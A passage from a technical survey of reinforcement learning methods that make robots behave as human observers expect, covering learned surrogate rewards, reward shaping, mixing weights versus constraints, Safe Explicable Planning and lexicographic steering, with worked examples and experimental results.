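With the same λ and the same feedback, the robot follows the observer's feedback when doing so loses 5 points and overrides it when following it would lose 195. The earlier product of two 0.9 policies couldn't distinguish these cases. The surrogate method can because it never converts the task reward into a separate policy, so it keeps the size of the margin.

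Like multiplication, the solution fails when the observer is certain that the robot will go south. π_H(north) is then zero, u_H is minus infinity, and the robot drives into the trap at any positive λ. Gong and Zhang avoid this by clipping the surrogate to a fixed range. If that range were −10 to 0, for example, one surprising step could subtract at most 40 points at λ = 4, far less than the 195 at stake in the trap version.

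### When later choices matter

For a longer task, the same algebra gives each trajectory a target weight of q(τ) × exp(return/λ). *MaxInfoRL* (2024) similarly describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a search for the policy whose trajectories come closest to a target weighted by exponentiated reward. But a robot chooses only its actions, and T_A determines where they lead, so the robot can only get as close to the target as its real surroundings allow. For example, if the observer wrongly thinks ice always makes the robot skid, no policy can produce the skids she expects.

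It also has to consider at each junction what it will do at the next one. When moves have certain, known outcomes, the value of a state works out as

V(s) = λ log Σ π_H(a|s) exp([r(s, a) + γV(s')] / λ).

This is a version of the standard recursion for soft-optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form. The value of the next state already includes the compromise that the robot will make there.

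The street example from the last section shows the difference. Street X had a reward of 6 under both reward functions, while street Z led to a junction where the task reward was 8 for turning left and the observer's reward was 8 for turning right. At a temperature of 1, the product of the two separately learned policies gave Z a probability of 0.98.

The robot now has λ = 1 and the observer's policy, which chooses Z with a probability of 0.88. At the second junction, the observer expects the robot to turn right with a probability of 0.9997. Turning left has a weight of 0.0003 × exp(8), or about 1, and turning right also has a weight of about 1, so the junction is worth about log 2, or 0.69. At the first junction, X has a weight of 0.12 × exp(6), or about 48, and Z has a weight of 0.88 × exp(0.69), or about 1.8. The robot therefore takes X 96% of the time.

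The feedback, the rewards and the temperature are the same as before, and only the planning has changed. The value of Z now reflects what the robot will actually earn at the second junction, so multiplication no longer gives the same answer.

### Learning the surrogate from comparisons

All this assumes that the robot knows u_H, which it has to learn. The observer watches two short clips, σ₁ and σ₂, and reports which one is more expected. Gong and Zhang fit her answers with a model that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had used for the question of which clip is better:

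P(she picks σ₁) = exp(Σu_H over σ₁) / [exp(Σu_H over σ₁) + exp(Σu_H over σ₂)].

If she picks the clip of the south road over the clip of the north road 90% of the time, the difference between their surrogate rewards must be log 9, about 2.2, which is also the difference between −0.11 and −2.30.

The agent starts with an untrained policy and an untrained surrogate, then repeats a cycle. It acts, stores what happened, and trains a model of the true transition function on the stored data, which it needs only to estimate the environment entropy. It selects pairs of clips, favouring those where it is most uncertain of the observer's answer, and fits u_H to her answers by minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. It then recalculates the rewards of its stored steps using the updated u_H. When it has enough data, it improves its policy with soft actor-critic, using the final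 objective above. The surrogate and the transition model are small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

The softmax model makes the strong assumption that people pick each answer in proportion to how likely they think it is. If the observer thinks south is nine times as likely as north, the model predicts that she will pick south nine times out of ten. But when asked which road she expects more, she might well pick south every time. The agent would then learn a much larger difference than the one she has in mind and treat a mild expectation as near-certainty.

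Careless answers have the opposite effect. Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but the formula in Explicable Policy Search does not. If an observer answers at random this often, she picks even an overwhelmingly more expected clip only 95% of the time, and the agent infers a difference in u_H of log 19, about 2.9. It infers almost the same difference for an unusual turn as for one she thought impossible.

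The choice of clips matters too, because if they start in different places, an observer may react to where the robot is rather than to what it does next. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains an agent on a learned human reward together with a task reward. It has people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles and mark the reasons for their choice, which the reward model learns to predict. People are still asked which clip they prefer, so the method would need new questions to measure what they expect.

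### Whether the surrogate is unique

In Proposition 1, Gong and Zhang state that exactly one reward function reproduces the observer's expected trajectories under the softmax model. They argue that matching the probabilities fixes the total of u_H along a trajectory up to a constant, C₁, because normalizing the probabilities cancels any common factor. For a one-step trajectory, this gives u_H = log T_H + log π_H + C₁. Summing this reward over a two-step trajectory would include C₁ twice, but the formula for the total includes it only once, so they conclude that C₁ must be zero.

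The surrogate network receives only the current state and action, but log T_H also depends on the next state. Suppose the observer thinks that a robot on the north road will skid with a probability of 0.8. Then u_H should be higher when the robot skids than when it gets through cleanly, but the network can give only one number for "north". Strictly, the reward function in the proposition exists in such a world only if it can also depend on the next state. The problem is partly repairable, because planning needs only the average of log T_H over the next states the action really leads to, and that average depends only on the current state and action. A network trained on clips of real behaviour may approximate that average, although the softmax fit doesn't guarantee it.

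The uniqueness proof also relies on trajectories of different lengths. If both clips always have k steps, adding a constant c to u_H at each step adds kc to both totals and leaves every predicted answer unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare segments of equal length, and note that the "position" of the learned rewards is "underdetermined" for their method.

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what can be learned about a reward from comparisons, assuming unlimited data and people who follow the softmax model. Comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward for every possible transition. These include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, which supply a zero point. If people compare only whole trajectories from the starting states, several reward functions still fit. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of minimum and maximum lengths to future work,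 but the example of adding c shows that Proposition 1 fails for clips of one fixed length.

The missing constant has no effect if every run lasts equally long, since each run gains the same amount, but it matters when the robot can choose between a short run and a long one. Suppose the north road takes 10 steps and the south road 20. Raising u_H by 0.2 per step gives the south road an extra 2 units of surrogate reward, which multiplies its odds by exp(2), about 7.4. In the slow version at λ = 4, ignoring discounting, the robot then goes south with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.72. Lowering u_H by 0.2 per step reduces the probability to 0.26. An observer comparing clips of equal length would give the same answers whether u_H was raised, lowered or left unchanged.

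This problem also occurs with hand-written rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer runs or delay the end of the task. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from their test tasks, though their main reason was that the timing of an episode's end can reveal what the task is. Where lengths have to vary, people can compare whole runs. *ICPL* (2024) did this with a method normally trained on fixed-length segments, after padding the shorter runs with zeros worked badly.

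Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique surrogate would require fitting it to all pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible. In their implementation they "simply normalize the learned rewards". If this means setting the average to zero and the spread to a fixed size, as Christiano and colleagues do, it chooses a constant per step without evidence that the constant is right, and it changes the weight of the feedback. For example, dividing u_H by 3 turns the observer's odds of 9 to 1 into about 2 to 1, and at λ = 4 the robot in the slow version goes south only 37% of the time. We therefore can't interpret a value of λ without knowing how the agent scaled the surrogate.

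### The bonus for unpredictable places

The policy-entropy term H_π is also used in soft actor-critic, where it encourages exploration. *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, which presents an earlier version of the method, describes its policy learning simply as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The environment-entropy term H_T is more unusual. On its own, it rewards the robot for going where the results of its actions are hard to predict. Gong and Zhang explain that the robot's choices matter less in such places, so its trajectories are more likely to match the observer's expectation even when its policy doesn't.

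In the exact objective, however, u_H cancels the bonus. For example, a robot on a windy street might end up in the left or right lane with equal probability. If the observer knows this, log T_H is log 0.5, or −0.69, for either lane. The environment entropy is +0.69, so the total is 0, the same as on a calm street whose outcome she also predicts correctly. If she doesn't know about the wind and gives the left lane a probability of 0.99, the average of log T_H is −2.31. The total is then −1.61, so the windy street is less explicable than the calm one.

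So a robot with the exact surrogate has no reason to seek out unpredictability for its own sake. Gong and Zhang's explanation would work better if the observer saw only where the robot went. Their derivation assumes that she also sees its actions, so an unexpected action counts against the robot however windy the street is. Noise she knows about can still help the robot if she is wrong about where an action leads on average, because wide scatter in the outcomes makes her error less noticeable.

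The cancellation fails when the agent clips or rescales the surrogate but leaves the entropy alone. If normalising halves u_H, the windy street scores −0.35 + 0.69, a net bonus of about 0.35 at each step. When states are continuous, their entropy also depends on the units. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100, about 4.6, to H_T for each coordinate at each step. In the exact objective, log T_H would fall by the same amount, but a surrogate learned from comparisons of equal length wouldn't reflect this drop.

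The agent may also estimate H_T poorly. Gong and Zhang train the transition model by minimising the squared error of its predictions. This teaches it the average outcome of an action, but squared error alone does little to teach it how widely the outcomes scatter, which the entropy measures. In a deterministic world with discrete states, H_T is zero. Gong notes that in deterministic domains the method becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with more than one objective.

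### Why a potential cannot do the same job

Most research on reward shaping has tried to prevent what Explicable Policy Search is designed to do. An extra reward can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes the optimal policy. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), which says how promising it is. For moving from s to s', the agent receives

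F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward.

Suppose an observer wants to steer the robot south, so she gives the sandy road a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it drives onto the sand. When it leaves the sand for its destination one step later, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total is zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, the potential adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state, so no policy can gain by going round in a loop. With this kind of reward, the cleaning robot from the first section could not gain reward by dirtying a room and cleaning it again.

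The potential must be zero wherever a run ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Otherwise a robot could finish on the sand and keep its bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that lacks this form can make the agent's final policy suboptimal for the original reward.

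A potential therefore affects only where the agent's learning starts. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values include the potential. Experience gradually replaces those initial values. In the slow version of the two-route problem, a robot with a high potential on the sand may try the south road at first, but it goes north once it has learned the returns of 95 and 90. A larger potential would only delay this.

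That is a valuable safeguard for a designer who distrusts the observer's advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes attempts to extend it to advice of any kind. A method from 2015 converted arbitrary rewards into potentials, but later work showed that it could alter the optimal policy. The proposed replacement fades the advice out during training. But if people's expectations are supposed to count after training, the surrogate reward has to be able to change the optimal policy, so neither potentials nor fading is suitable.

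The undetermined constant in u_H doesn't affect the optimal policy in a task that never ends, because adding c to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with the potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the final potential must be zero, so a constant reward per step can't be written as potential-based shaping and can change the optimal policy.

Part of the surrogate is itself a potential. Suppose the observer's beliefs are correct, every action has one certain outcome, and she expects a soft-optimal policy for her own reward r_H at temperature T. Then log T_H is zero, and

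u_H = [r_H + γV_H(s') − V_H(s)] / T,

where V_H(s) is the value she assigns to state s. The V_H terms have exactly the form of a potential-based reward. Skalse and colleagues show that such terms leave soft-optimal policies unchanged as well as optimal ones. What remains is her reward, so a robot trained on r + λu_H behaves as if the designer had written r + (λ/T)r_H. If she also wants the same thing as the designer, this is only the task reward on a larger scale, which supports Gong's remark that the method reduces to standard reinforcement learning when the observer has no bias.

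If she is wrong about the ice, the values no longer cancel. Her expectation for the north road is low because she imagines a skid, but the robot arrives safely in a state she values more highly. The difference stays in u_H as a penalty for going north, and the safe arrival adds a further penalty if she thought it unlikely. The robot continues to receive both penalties no matter how well it learns that the road is safe.

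## Why a fixed mixing weight can fail, and what constraints change

The designer must choose the weight λ in Explicable Policy Search, and policy shaping needs a similar weight if the observer is to count for more or less than the task reward. The designer usually picks this weight once, and the agent then uses it on tasks where pleasing the observer reduces the task reward by very different amounts.

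### Weighting a product of policies

A simple way to weight a product is to give the agent's policy π_A the exponent 1 − w and the observer's policy π_H the exponent w:

π ∝ π_A^(1−w) × π_H^w.

The robot ignores the observer at w = 0 and copies her at w = 1. Suppose π_A gives north a probability of 0.9 in both versions of the two-route problem. The odds of going south are 9^(2w−1) to 1. At w = 0.75 they are 3 to 1, so the robot goes south with probability 0.75 in both versions. Its expected return is 91.25 in the slow version, close to the maximum of 95, but −51.25 in the trap version.

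Lowering w doesn't solve this. At w = 0.25 the robot still goes south a quarter of the time, and its expected return in the trap version is 46.25. Even at w = 0 it drives into the trap one time in ten, because π_A does.

A soft-optimal π_A with a fixed temperature T helps here, as it did in the plain product. At T = 2.28 and w = 0.75, the robot still goes south with probability 0.75 in the slow version, but only about 3 times in a billion in the trap version. For a single decision, this weighted product favours the same road as Explicable Policy Search with λ = wT/(1 − w), but less strongly.

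### The range of λ that works

In Explicable Policy Search, the odds of going south are 9 × exp(−L/λ) to 1, where L is the return the robot loses by going south. The two roads are equally likely when λ = L / log 9, which is about 2.3 in the slow version (L = 5) and about 89 in the trap version (L = 195). With any λ between these values, the robot is more likely to go south when the sand is slow and north when it is a trap.

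That range is wide, but favouring north is a low standard when the other road is a trap. At λ = 80, the robot still drives into the sand 44% of the time. To keep that rate below one run in a thousand, λ must be under about 21.

Suppose the designer multiplies every task reward by ten. An agent that maximises only the task reward behaves as before. But the losses become 50 and 1,950, so the workable range of λ becomes roughly 23 to 890. Before the change, the robot at λ = 4 went south with probability 0.72 in the slow version. Now it almost always goes north in both versions and takes the slow road only about 3 times in 100,000, although the roads and the observer's beliefs are the same.

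With more varied tasks, there may be no λ that works for all of them. Suppose the robot also makes a long delivery worth 2,000 points, on which taking the sandy road loses 100 points, and a short one worth 20, on which the sandy road is a trap and loses 60. The designer is willing to give up 5% of a return to meet the observer's expectation, but not to lose a parcel. If the observer expects south with probability 0.9 each time, the robot favours south on the long delivery only if λ is above about 46, and north on the short one only if λ is below about 27.

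A designer who would give up 100 points on one delivery but not 60 on another has arguably put the wrong numbers in the reward. A fixed λ makes sense if a point means the same thing on every task and the designer knows how many points a unit of explicability is worth. λ is then that number of points. But designers often choose reward values to make learning work, and few people could say how many points they would give up for one unit of log-probability.

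A designer can sometimes calculate a safe weight if she knows how large each term can become. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) gives a proof of this kind. Policies that meet all the requirements receive a bonus α, and the weight μ on the running cost is negative but above −α/τ, where τ is an upper limit on the accumulated cost. At least one acceptable policy then has a weighted cost smaller than its bonus, so its return is positive. Unacceptable policies have returns of zero or less, so the policy with the highest return is acceptable. For the delivery robot, a similar calculation would need limits on the length of a route and on the penalty for each surprising step.

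Without such limits, the designer has to find the weights by trial and error. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states that this tuning can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, even for an expert, because the weight on a reward has no straightforward relation to how much of that reward the final policy earns.

### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose a robot has three possible behaviours, each scored on task reward and then on how well it suits the observer: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights 1 − w and w, the totals are 10(1 − w), 10w and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so no weight selects (4, 4), even though only that behaviour does tolerably well on both scores. Changing w only switches the robot from one extreme to the other at w = 0.5. If the third behaviour scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6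 would select it. A weighted sum can select a compromise only if it lies on or above the straight line between the extremes.

This changes if the robot can randomise. If it tosses a coin to choose between the first two behaviours, its average score is (5, 5), which beats the third behaviour's (4, 4) on both counts. So if only averages matter, the weighted sum loses nothing by ignoring the third behaviour. But on any single run, the coin toss gives the robot a zero on one count. If the observer needs every run to be tolerable, the third behaviour is better.

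The weighted sum also gives the robot no reason to toss the coin. Suppose the designer wants the highest task score for which the second score averages at least 4. The best policy uses the first behaviour 60% of the time and the second 40%, for an average of (6, 4). At w = 0.5, this policy and every other mixture have the same weighted total as the two extremes. At any other weight, one of the extremes has a higher total than any mixture.

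In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use a simple example to show that some tasks with several reward thresholds have an optimal policy that no linear combination of the rewards induces. Methods that adjust the weights during training can fail for the same reason, since they also end up maximising a linear combination. They propose making the weights part of the state and letting them keep changing while the agent acts. In the earlier robot example, the robot would switch to the second behaviour whenever its second score fell behind, and switch back once it caught up.

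This limit matters less for Explicable Policy Search because, under KL divergence, a mixed policy scores higher than the weighted average of the policies it mixes. In the two-route problem, always going north has an explicability of −2.30 and always going south −0.11. A robot that goes south 90% of the time scores 0, compared with a weighted average of about −0.32. As λ rises from zero, the best probability of going south rises smoothly from 0 towards 0.9, so each probability in between is the unique best choice for some λ. This depends on the policy-entropy term. Without it, explicability becomes a plain average again and the ties return.

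### A constraint sets λ for each task

The designer can set a minimum expected return, d₀, instead of a fixed weight on explicability. The robot then maximises explicability while keeping its expected return at or above d₀.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

explicability + ν × (return − d₀),

where the algorithm looks for a multiplier ν, zero or higher, at which the best policy respects the limit. Dividing by ν gives return + (1/ν) × explicability, apart from a constant. This is the objective of Explicable Policy Search with λ = 1/ν. A constraint therefore still uses a λ, but the algorithm finds a new one for each task.

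In the two-route problem, suppose the limit d₀ is 90. In the slow version every policy returns at least 90, so the limit has no effect, ν is 0, and λ is in effect infinite. The robot goes south 90% of the time, as the observer expects. In the trap version the robot can go south at most once in 39 runs, which corresponds to a λ of about 33. If the designer multiplies the rewards by ten, she has to change the limit to 900, but the algorithm then finds the new λ of about 330 by itself.

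*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) proves that the best policy under constraints is also optimal for an ordinary task with a modified reward, and that only the binding constraints modify it. A fixed weight modifies the reward on every task, whether or not the task reward needs protecting. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) point out in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that each set of penalty coefficients has its own optimal solution. A designer who fixes the coefficients therefore fixes the compromise before seeing what it is.

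A limit on expected return can still allow failures, because it constrains only the average over runs. In the trap version, the robot still gets stuck once in every 39 runs, and the other 38 earn enough return to keep the average within the limit. With d₀ = 50, it could get stuck in 23% of runs. This may be acceptable if a van can retrieve the robot, but not if getting stuck means that it sinks in a river.

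### Safe Explicable Planning

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) adds a safety limit to explicable planning. In its motivating example, a robot hands a box to a person who expects it to use the nearer of two spots, close to a cup. Knocking over an empty cup hardly matters, but spilling a full one could cause an electric shock. The person cannot see whether the cup is full, so her expectation is the same in both cases, as at the fork in the road. Hanni and colleagues object to λ because cost and explicability are on different scales and nothing in the weighted sum of the two limits how much the robot may sacrifice to look normal.

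They assume that the robot knows both its own model of the task and the observer's. The two models may differ in their discount factors as well as in their transition functions and rewards. Hanni and colleagues also replace KL divergence with a simpler measure of explicability, the return that a policy would earn if the observer's model were correct. This treats her as fully rational, so that she expects a policy more if it earns more in her model. The planner maximises this return subject to

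V^π(s) ≥ δV*(s) in every state s.

Here V^π(s) is the policy's real expected return from state s, V*(s) is the best possible one, and δ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

With δ = 0.94, the robot at the fork must earn at least 89.3, which allows the south road in the slow version and forbids it in the trap version. The method considers only deterministic policies, so it also rules out taking the trap road once in 39 runs. It handles the long and short deliveries correctly too, because losing 100 out of 2,000 on the long delivery leaves 95% of the return, while getting trapped on the short delivery makes the return negative.

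Multiplying the reward by ten does not change how strict a percentage requirement is, but adding a constant to every return does. The requirement is also impossible to meet when the best possible return is negative. If that return is −10 from some state, 90% of it is −9, which no policy can achieve. Because the condition applies in every state, the designer has to write the reward so that V*, the best possible return, is never below zero.

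She also has to know in advance roughly what returns safe and unsafe behaviour earn. Hanni and colleagues explain how to choose δ for a grid world in which the robot walks past a cliff. The best route runs along the edge and earns 94. The longest safe detour earns 90, and falling off earns far less, so they suggest a δ of about 90/94, or 0.957. A δ chosen this way is easier to justify than a particular λ.

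#### Searching for a policy

The constraint applies to one model and the objective to another, so the usual methods for constrained problems do not work. Hanni and colleagues search through whole policies instead. Even a small cliff grid with 16 states and four actions has 4¹⁶ deterministic policies, or about 4.3 billion. To narrow the search, they first remove any action whose Q-value is below δ times the best Q-value in that state, because no policy that uses it could satisfy the constraint. Starting from the task-optimal policy, the search then replaces one action at a time with a worse one, and abandons a branch when its policy violates the constraint.

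The search can return several policies because the best policy for the observer may depend on the starting state. It returns the Pareto set, which contains the policies for which no permitted alternative is at least as good from every state and better from at least one. Hanni and colleagues also offer a much faster greedy search that returns a single policy from this set.

Hanni and colleagues tested the searches on cliff grids and a cave game. In the cliff grids, the robot can walk safely along the edge, but the observer thinks it may slip. In the game, an agent collects gold coins and leaves a cave while a monster, the wumpus, chases it. The agent's moves always succeed, but the observer thinks they sometimes fail, so going near the wumpus looks riskier to her than it is. The cave has 2,116 states, which they sorted into 15 groups that each share one action. The table gives results for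 the exhaustive search after bad actions were removed.

| δ | Small cliff: policies examined | Small cliff: minutes | Cave: policies examined | Cave: minutes | Cave: policies in the Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 13 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 7,424 | 4.3 | 179 | 4.1 | 25 |
| 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 |

The greedy search took about 0.01 minutes on the small cliff and at most 0.2 minutes in the cave. Hanni and colleagues sorted the 301 states of a larger cliff grid into 10 groups, and the exhaustive search there took 25 minutes at δ = 0.90. Grouping keeps the theoretical guarantees only if all the states in each group require the same action.

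The resulting behaviour is a sensible compromise in each case. The task-optimal robot walks along the cliff edge, and the observer expects it to stay as far away as possible. The safe explicable robot keeps some distance without going all the way round. In the cave, the task-optimal agent collects both coins close to the wumpus, and the observer expects it to keep away and take only one. With δ = 0.90, the agent takes a longer path that collects both coins at a cautious distance. But when the limit leaves many policies, someone still has to decide what matters in choosing between them. Here the Pareto set contained 197, and Hanni and colleagues picked this one by scoring each on its average distance from the wumpus.

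Hanni and colleagues also used the greedy search on a real robot, a MOVO, which had to bring a napkin to a dining table. The user expected the napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water restricted the arm's movement. The task-optimal behaviour was to put the napkin next to the vase, away from her. With δ = 0.85, the robot moved its base round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. In both cases it gave up some return to meet her expectation without reaching past the vase. The user's beliefs were written into the program by hand, so the experiment tests the planner and not whether a robot can find out what someone expects.

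### Safe Explicable Policy Search

A robot with continuous states and actions cannot search through policies one by one. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, therefore bring a limit of this kind to reinforcement learning, using the surrogate reward u_H from Explicable Policy Search. They describe λ as "semantically confusing", since it compares reward with entropy and takes trial and error to set. They also point out that with any λ above zero, an agent can do badly at the task, or even fail it, and make up the difference in explicability. Their agent maximises

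E[Σ γ^t u_H]

subject to E[Σ γ^t r] ≥ d₀ and E[Σ γ^t c_i] ≤ d_i for each safety cost c_i.

Separate safety costs improve on the planning method, which counts behaviour as unsafe only if it has a low return. A robot might get a good return by driving quickly past pedestrians. With a separate cost for coming too close to people, the designer can forbid this however high the return.

The agent learns with Constrained Policy Optimization, an existing algorithm that improves the policy in small steps and checks each step against the constraints. Its standard solution handles one constraint, so Hanni and colleagues derived a formula for two, the return limit and one safety cost. While the policy satisfies both, each step follows the direction

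g + ν₀b₀ − ν₁b₁,

which the algorithm then rescales to keep the step small. Here g is the direction that most increases the surrogate reward, b₀ the one that most increases task reward, and b₁ the one that most increases the safety cost. The agent recalculates ν₀ and ν₁ at every step and sets either to zero when its constraint is not in danger. In other words, it still follows a weighted sum, but with weights that change throughout training. If the policy breaks a constraint, the agent ignores explicability until it has repaired the problem.

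#### What happens without the entropy terms

The surrogate objective in Explicable Policy Search also includes the entropies of the policy and the environment. Hanni and colleagues drop both because each would need its own weight. The agent then looks for the most expected trajectory it can produce instead of trying to match the observer's distribution, which they acknowledge leads to narrower behaviour. In the slow version with d₀ = 90, the robot goes south in every run, compared with nine runs out of ten under the full objective.

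In that example the change is harmless and perhaps an improvement, since few observers would want the robot to surprise them one time in ten for the sake of accuracy. The change matters more when the surroundings are unpredictable. Without the environment entropy, the windy street from the last section scores −0.69 and a calm one scores 0, so the robot avoids wind that the observer fully expected.

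The method takes u_H as given, so errors in learning it, such as a wrong constant at each step, still affect the agent's choices within the constraints.

#### Experiments in simulation and with a robot arm

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The user did not know about the hazards and wanted the robot to avoid some boxes that she thought were fragile. Hanni and colleagues compared their constrained agent with agents that maximised only the task reward, only the surrogate, or a weighted sum of the two (with λ = 2, the best value they found). The task-only agent took the shortest path and pushed a box aside. The surrogate-only and weighted agents avoided the boxes but drove through hazards. The constrained agent avoided both the boxes and the hazards and reached the goal efficiently.

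This shows that the method can work as intended, but it is a weak test of constraints against weights because none of the other agents had access to the safety cost. Hanni and colleagues also report that the constrained agent earned more task reward than the others. The agent trained only on task reward should have scored highest, so some of the difference may come from the training algorithm, since the other agents used a different one, Proximal Policy Optimization. The results are averages over only three runs.

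A second experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and the user expected it to press two buttons on the way. The task reward also gave points for the buttons but penalised detours. All three agents used Constrained Policy Optimization with a safety constraint. With no limit on task return, the agent pressed both buttons and earned a poor task return. With d₀ = 0 and a safety limit of 2.5, the constrained agent pressed only the nearer button. The third agent maximised the surrogate plus the task reward with λ = 3. It also pressed the nearer button, but it wandered on the way and earned less task reward.

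Even here, Hanni and colleagues report only one value of λ. Because a constraint amounts to choosing a λ for the task, another value might have worked as well as the limit. The wandering suggests that λ = 3 was a poor choice, or that the combined reward was hard to learn from. It doesn't show that every weighted sum has this problem.

In another experiment, a UR5 robot arm helped set a table. The user expected it to put a cup close to him, but reaching there risked knocking over a glass. When the robot followed only the task reward, it put the cup beside the glass, away from him. When it followed only his expectation, it knocked the glass over (an empty plastic bottle stood in for the glass). With a weighted sum of the two, it picked up the glass, put it elsewhere and then delivered the cup. With the constraint, it gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup where he expected it. The last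 two methods both met his expectation, but the constrained one used fewer movements.

Hanni and colleagues acknowledge several remaining problems. The search can fail if no policy satisfies both limits. The designer can then relax the limit on task return, but Hanni and colleagues have no way to bound how far. The formula covers only two constraints, and each extra one makes the solution more complicated. The safety guarantee holds only on average, so the robot may break a limit on a particular run, as it did when it got stuck in one run out of 39.

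### Putting one objective strictly first

A designer can also rank the objectives, so that no gain in a lower one makes up for a loss in a higher one. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) compares this approach directly with fixed weights. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The objectives it tests come from maps, sensors and written specifications, so the study is evidence about mixing weights in general but not about rewards learned from people.

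They start with a trained robot policy, leave it unchanged, and adjust the paths it proposes. Each path has a feasibility cost g, which comes first, and a preference cost f. To improve a path, the method moves it in the direction that reduces

∇f + m∇g, where m = max[0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / ‖∇g‖²].

The gradients ∇f and ∇g show how each cost changes as the path moves, and φ is the rate at which g must fall. If reducing f already reduces g fast enough, m is zero. Otherwise m is just large enough to reach the required rate. So m is a weight recalculated at every step, like the multipliers in Safe Explicable Policy Search. Finally, the robot keeps the paths whose g is within a small tolerance of the lowest and picks the one with the lowest f.

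#### Where fixed weights did worse

Jia and How expected fixed weights to work poorly when the size of the costs varies a lot from task to task. A long delivery can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that gives feasibility priority on the short route may not do so on the long one. They tested this with a simulated delivery robot on 60 journeys of 9 to 66 metres. The robot could not reliably climb steps above 10 centimetres, and its operator wanted it to stay off lawns. They tried 12 settings of the weight and step size on seven journeys, then ran the best three on all 60.

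Over three repeats, the unsteered robot completed an average of 44.3 journeys and crossed 9.24 metres of lawn per journey. The three weighted versions completed 49.7 to 51.0 journeys and crossed 6.34 to 6.84 metres of lawn per journey. The ranked version completed 56.0 journeys and crossed 2.60 metres per journey. It got stuck at steps on 2.0 journeys, compared with 5.7 to 8.3 for the weighted versions, but it drove about 9 metres further per journey.

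The ranked method lost its advantage on short manipulation tasks, where the costs were of similar size every time. In the LIBERO benchmark, where a robot arm carried objects while avoiding others, the ranked method succeeded in 81% of episodes and a tuned weight in 78%. Jia and How regard the two as indistinguishable.

#### How much tuning a weight needs

To test how hard it is to find a good weight, Jia and How had a robot arm guide a rod between six obstacles along a requested route. They varied the weight on feasibility from 0.001 to 1,000. The robot succeeded in every episode only at a weight of 1. At 0.01, its success rate was 45%. At weights of 10 and above, it was 90%, but the robot largely stopped following the requested route. The ranked method also has a setting, which controls how quickly g must fall, but the method succeeded in every episode at settings from 0.1 to 1,000.

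The best weight also depended on the step size, which controls how strongly the method pushes the path at each update.

| Method | Success, step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Fixed weight 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| Fixed weight 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |
| Ranked, same setting throughout | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

A weight of 1 was best at the smallest step size, but a weight of 0.1 did much better at the largest. Jia and How say of this experiment, "We do not claim a significant advantage in mean success here." They claim instead that the ranked method needs less tuning and gives more repeatable results, which the figures support.

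In a simpler task with three ranked costs (hitting a wall, crossing a lawn and path length), only five of 20 weight settings avoided all wall collisions. The best of these gave the wall a weight of 30 and the lawn a weight of 3. With that setting, the robot crossed about as much lawn as it did with the ranked method. Raising the lawn's weight to 10 made the robot hit a wall in 189 of 200 episodes. A designer who had found the good setting would have little warning that a modest change could cause this.

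Ranking the costs does not make the robot plan further ahead. The ranked version failed on 12 of the 180 delivery journeys. In three of those failures, steering led the robot into an area with low costs nearby but no way out. It had dropped off the pavement and couldn't climb back.

A strict ranking is also too rigid for the two-route problem. If task reward comes first, the robot always goes north, because 95 is more than 90, and the observer's expectation never matters. If the designer adds a tolerance of 5 points, the robot goes south in the slow version and still goes north in the trap version. The tolerance does the same job as d₀ or δ, and the designer has to choose it the same way, by deciding how much task reward she is prepared to lose.

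## Simulated teachers who are noisy or often silent

Many tests of policy shaping and competing methods replace the human teacher with a program. The program has access to the best action in every state, but it mislabels some actions at random and leaves others unlabeled. Researchers can then set the error rate exactly and repeat a run hundreds of times, which would be far too slow with people.

### Eight ways to use a recorded trainer

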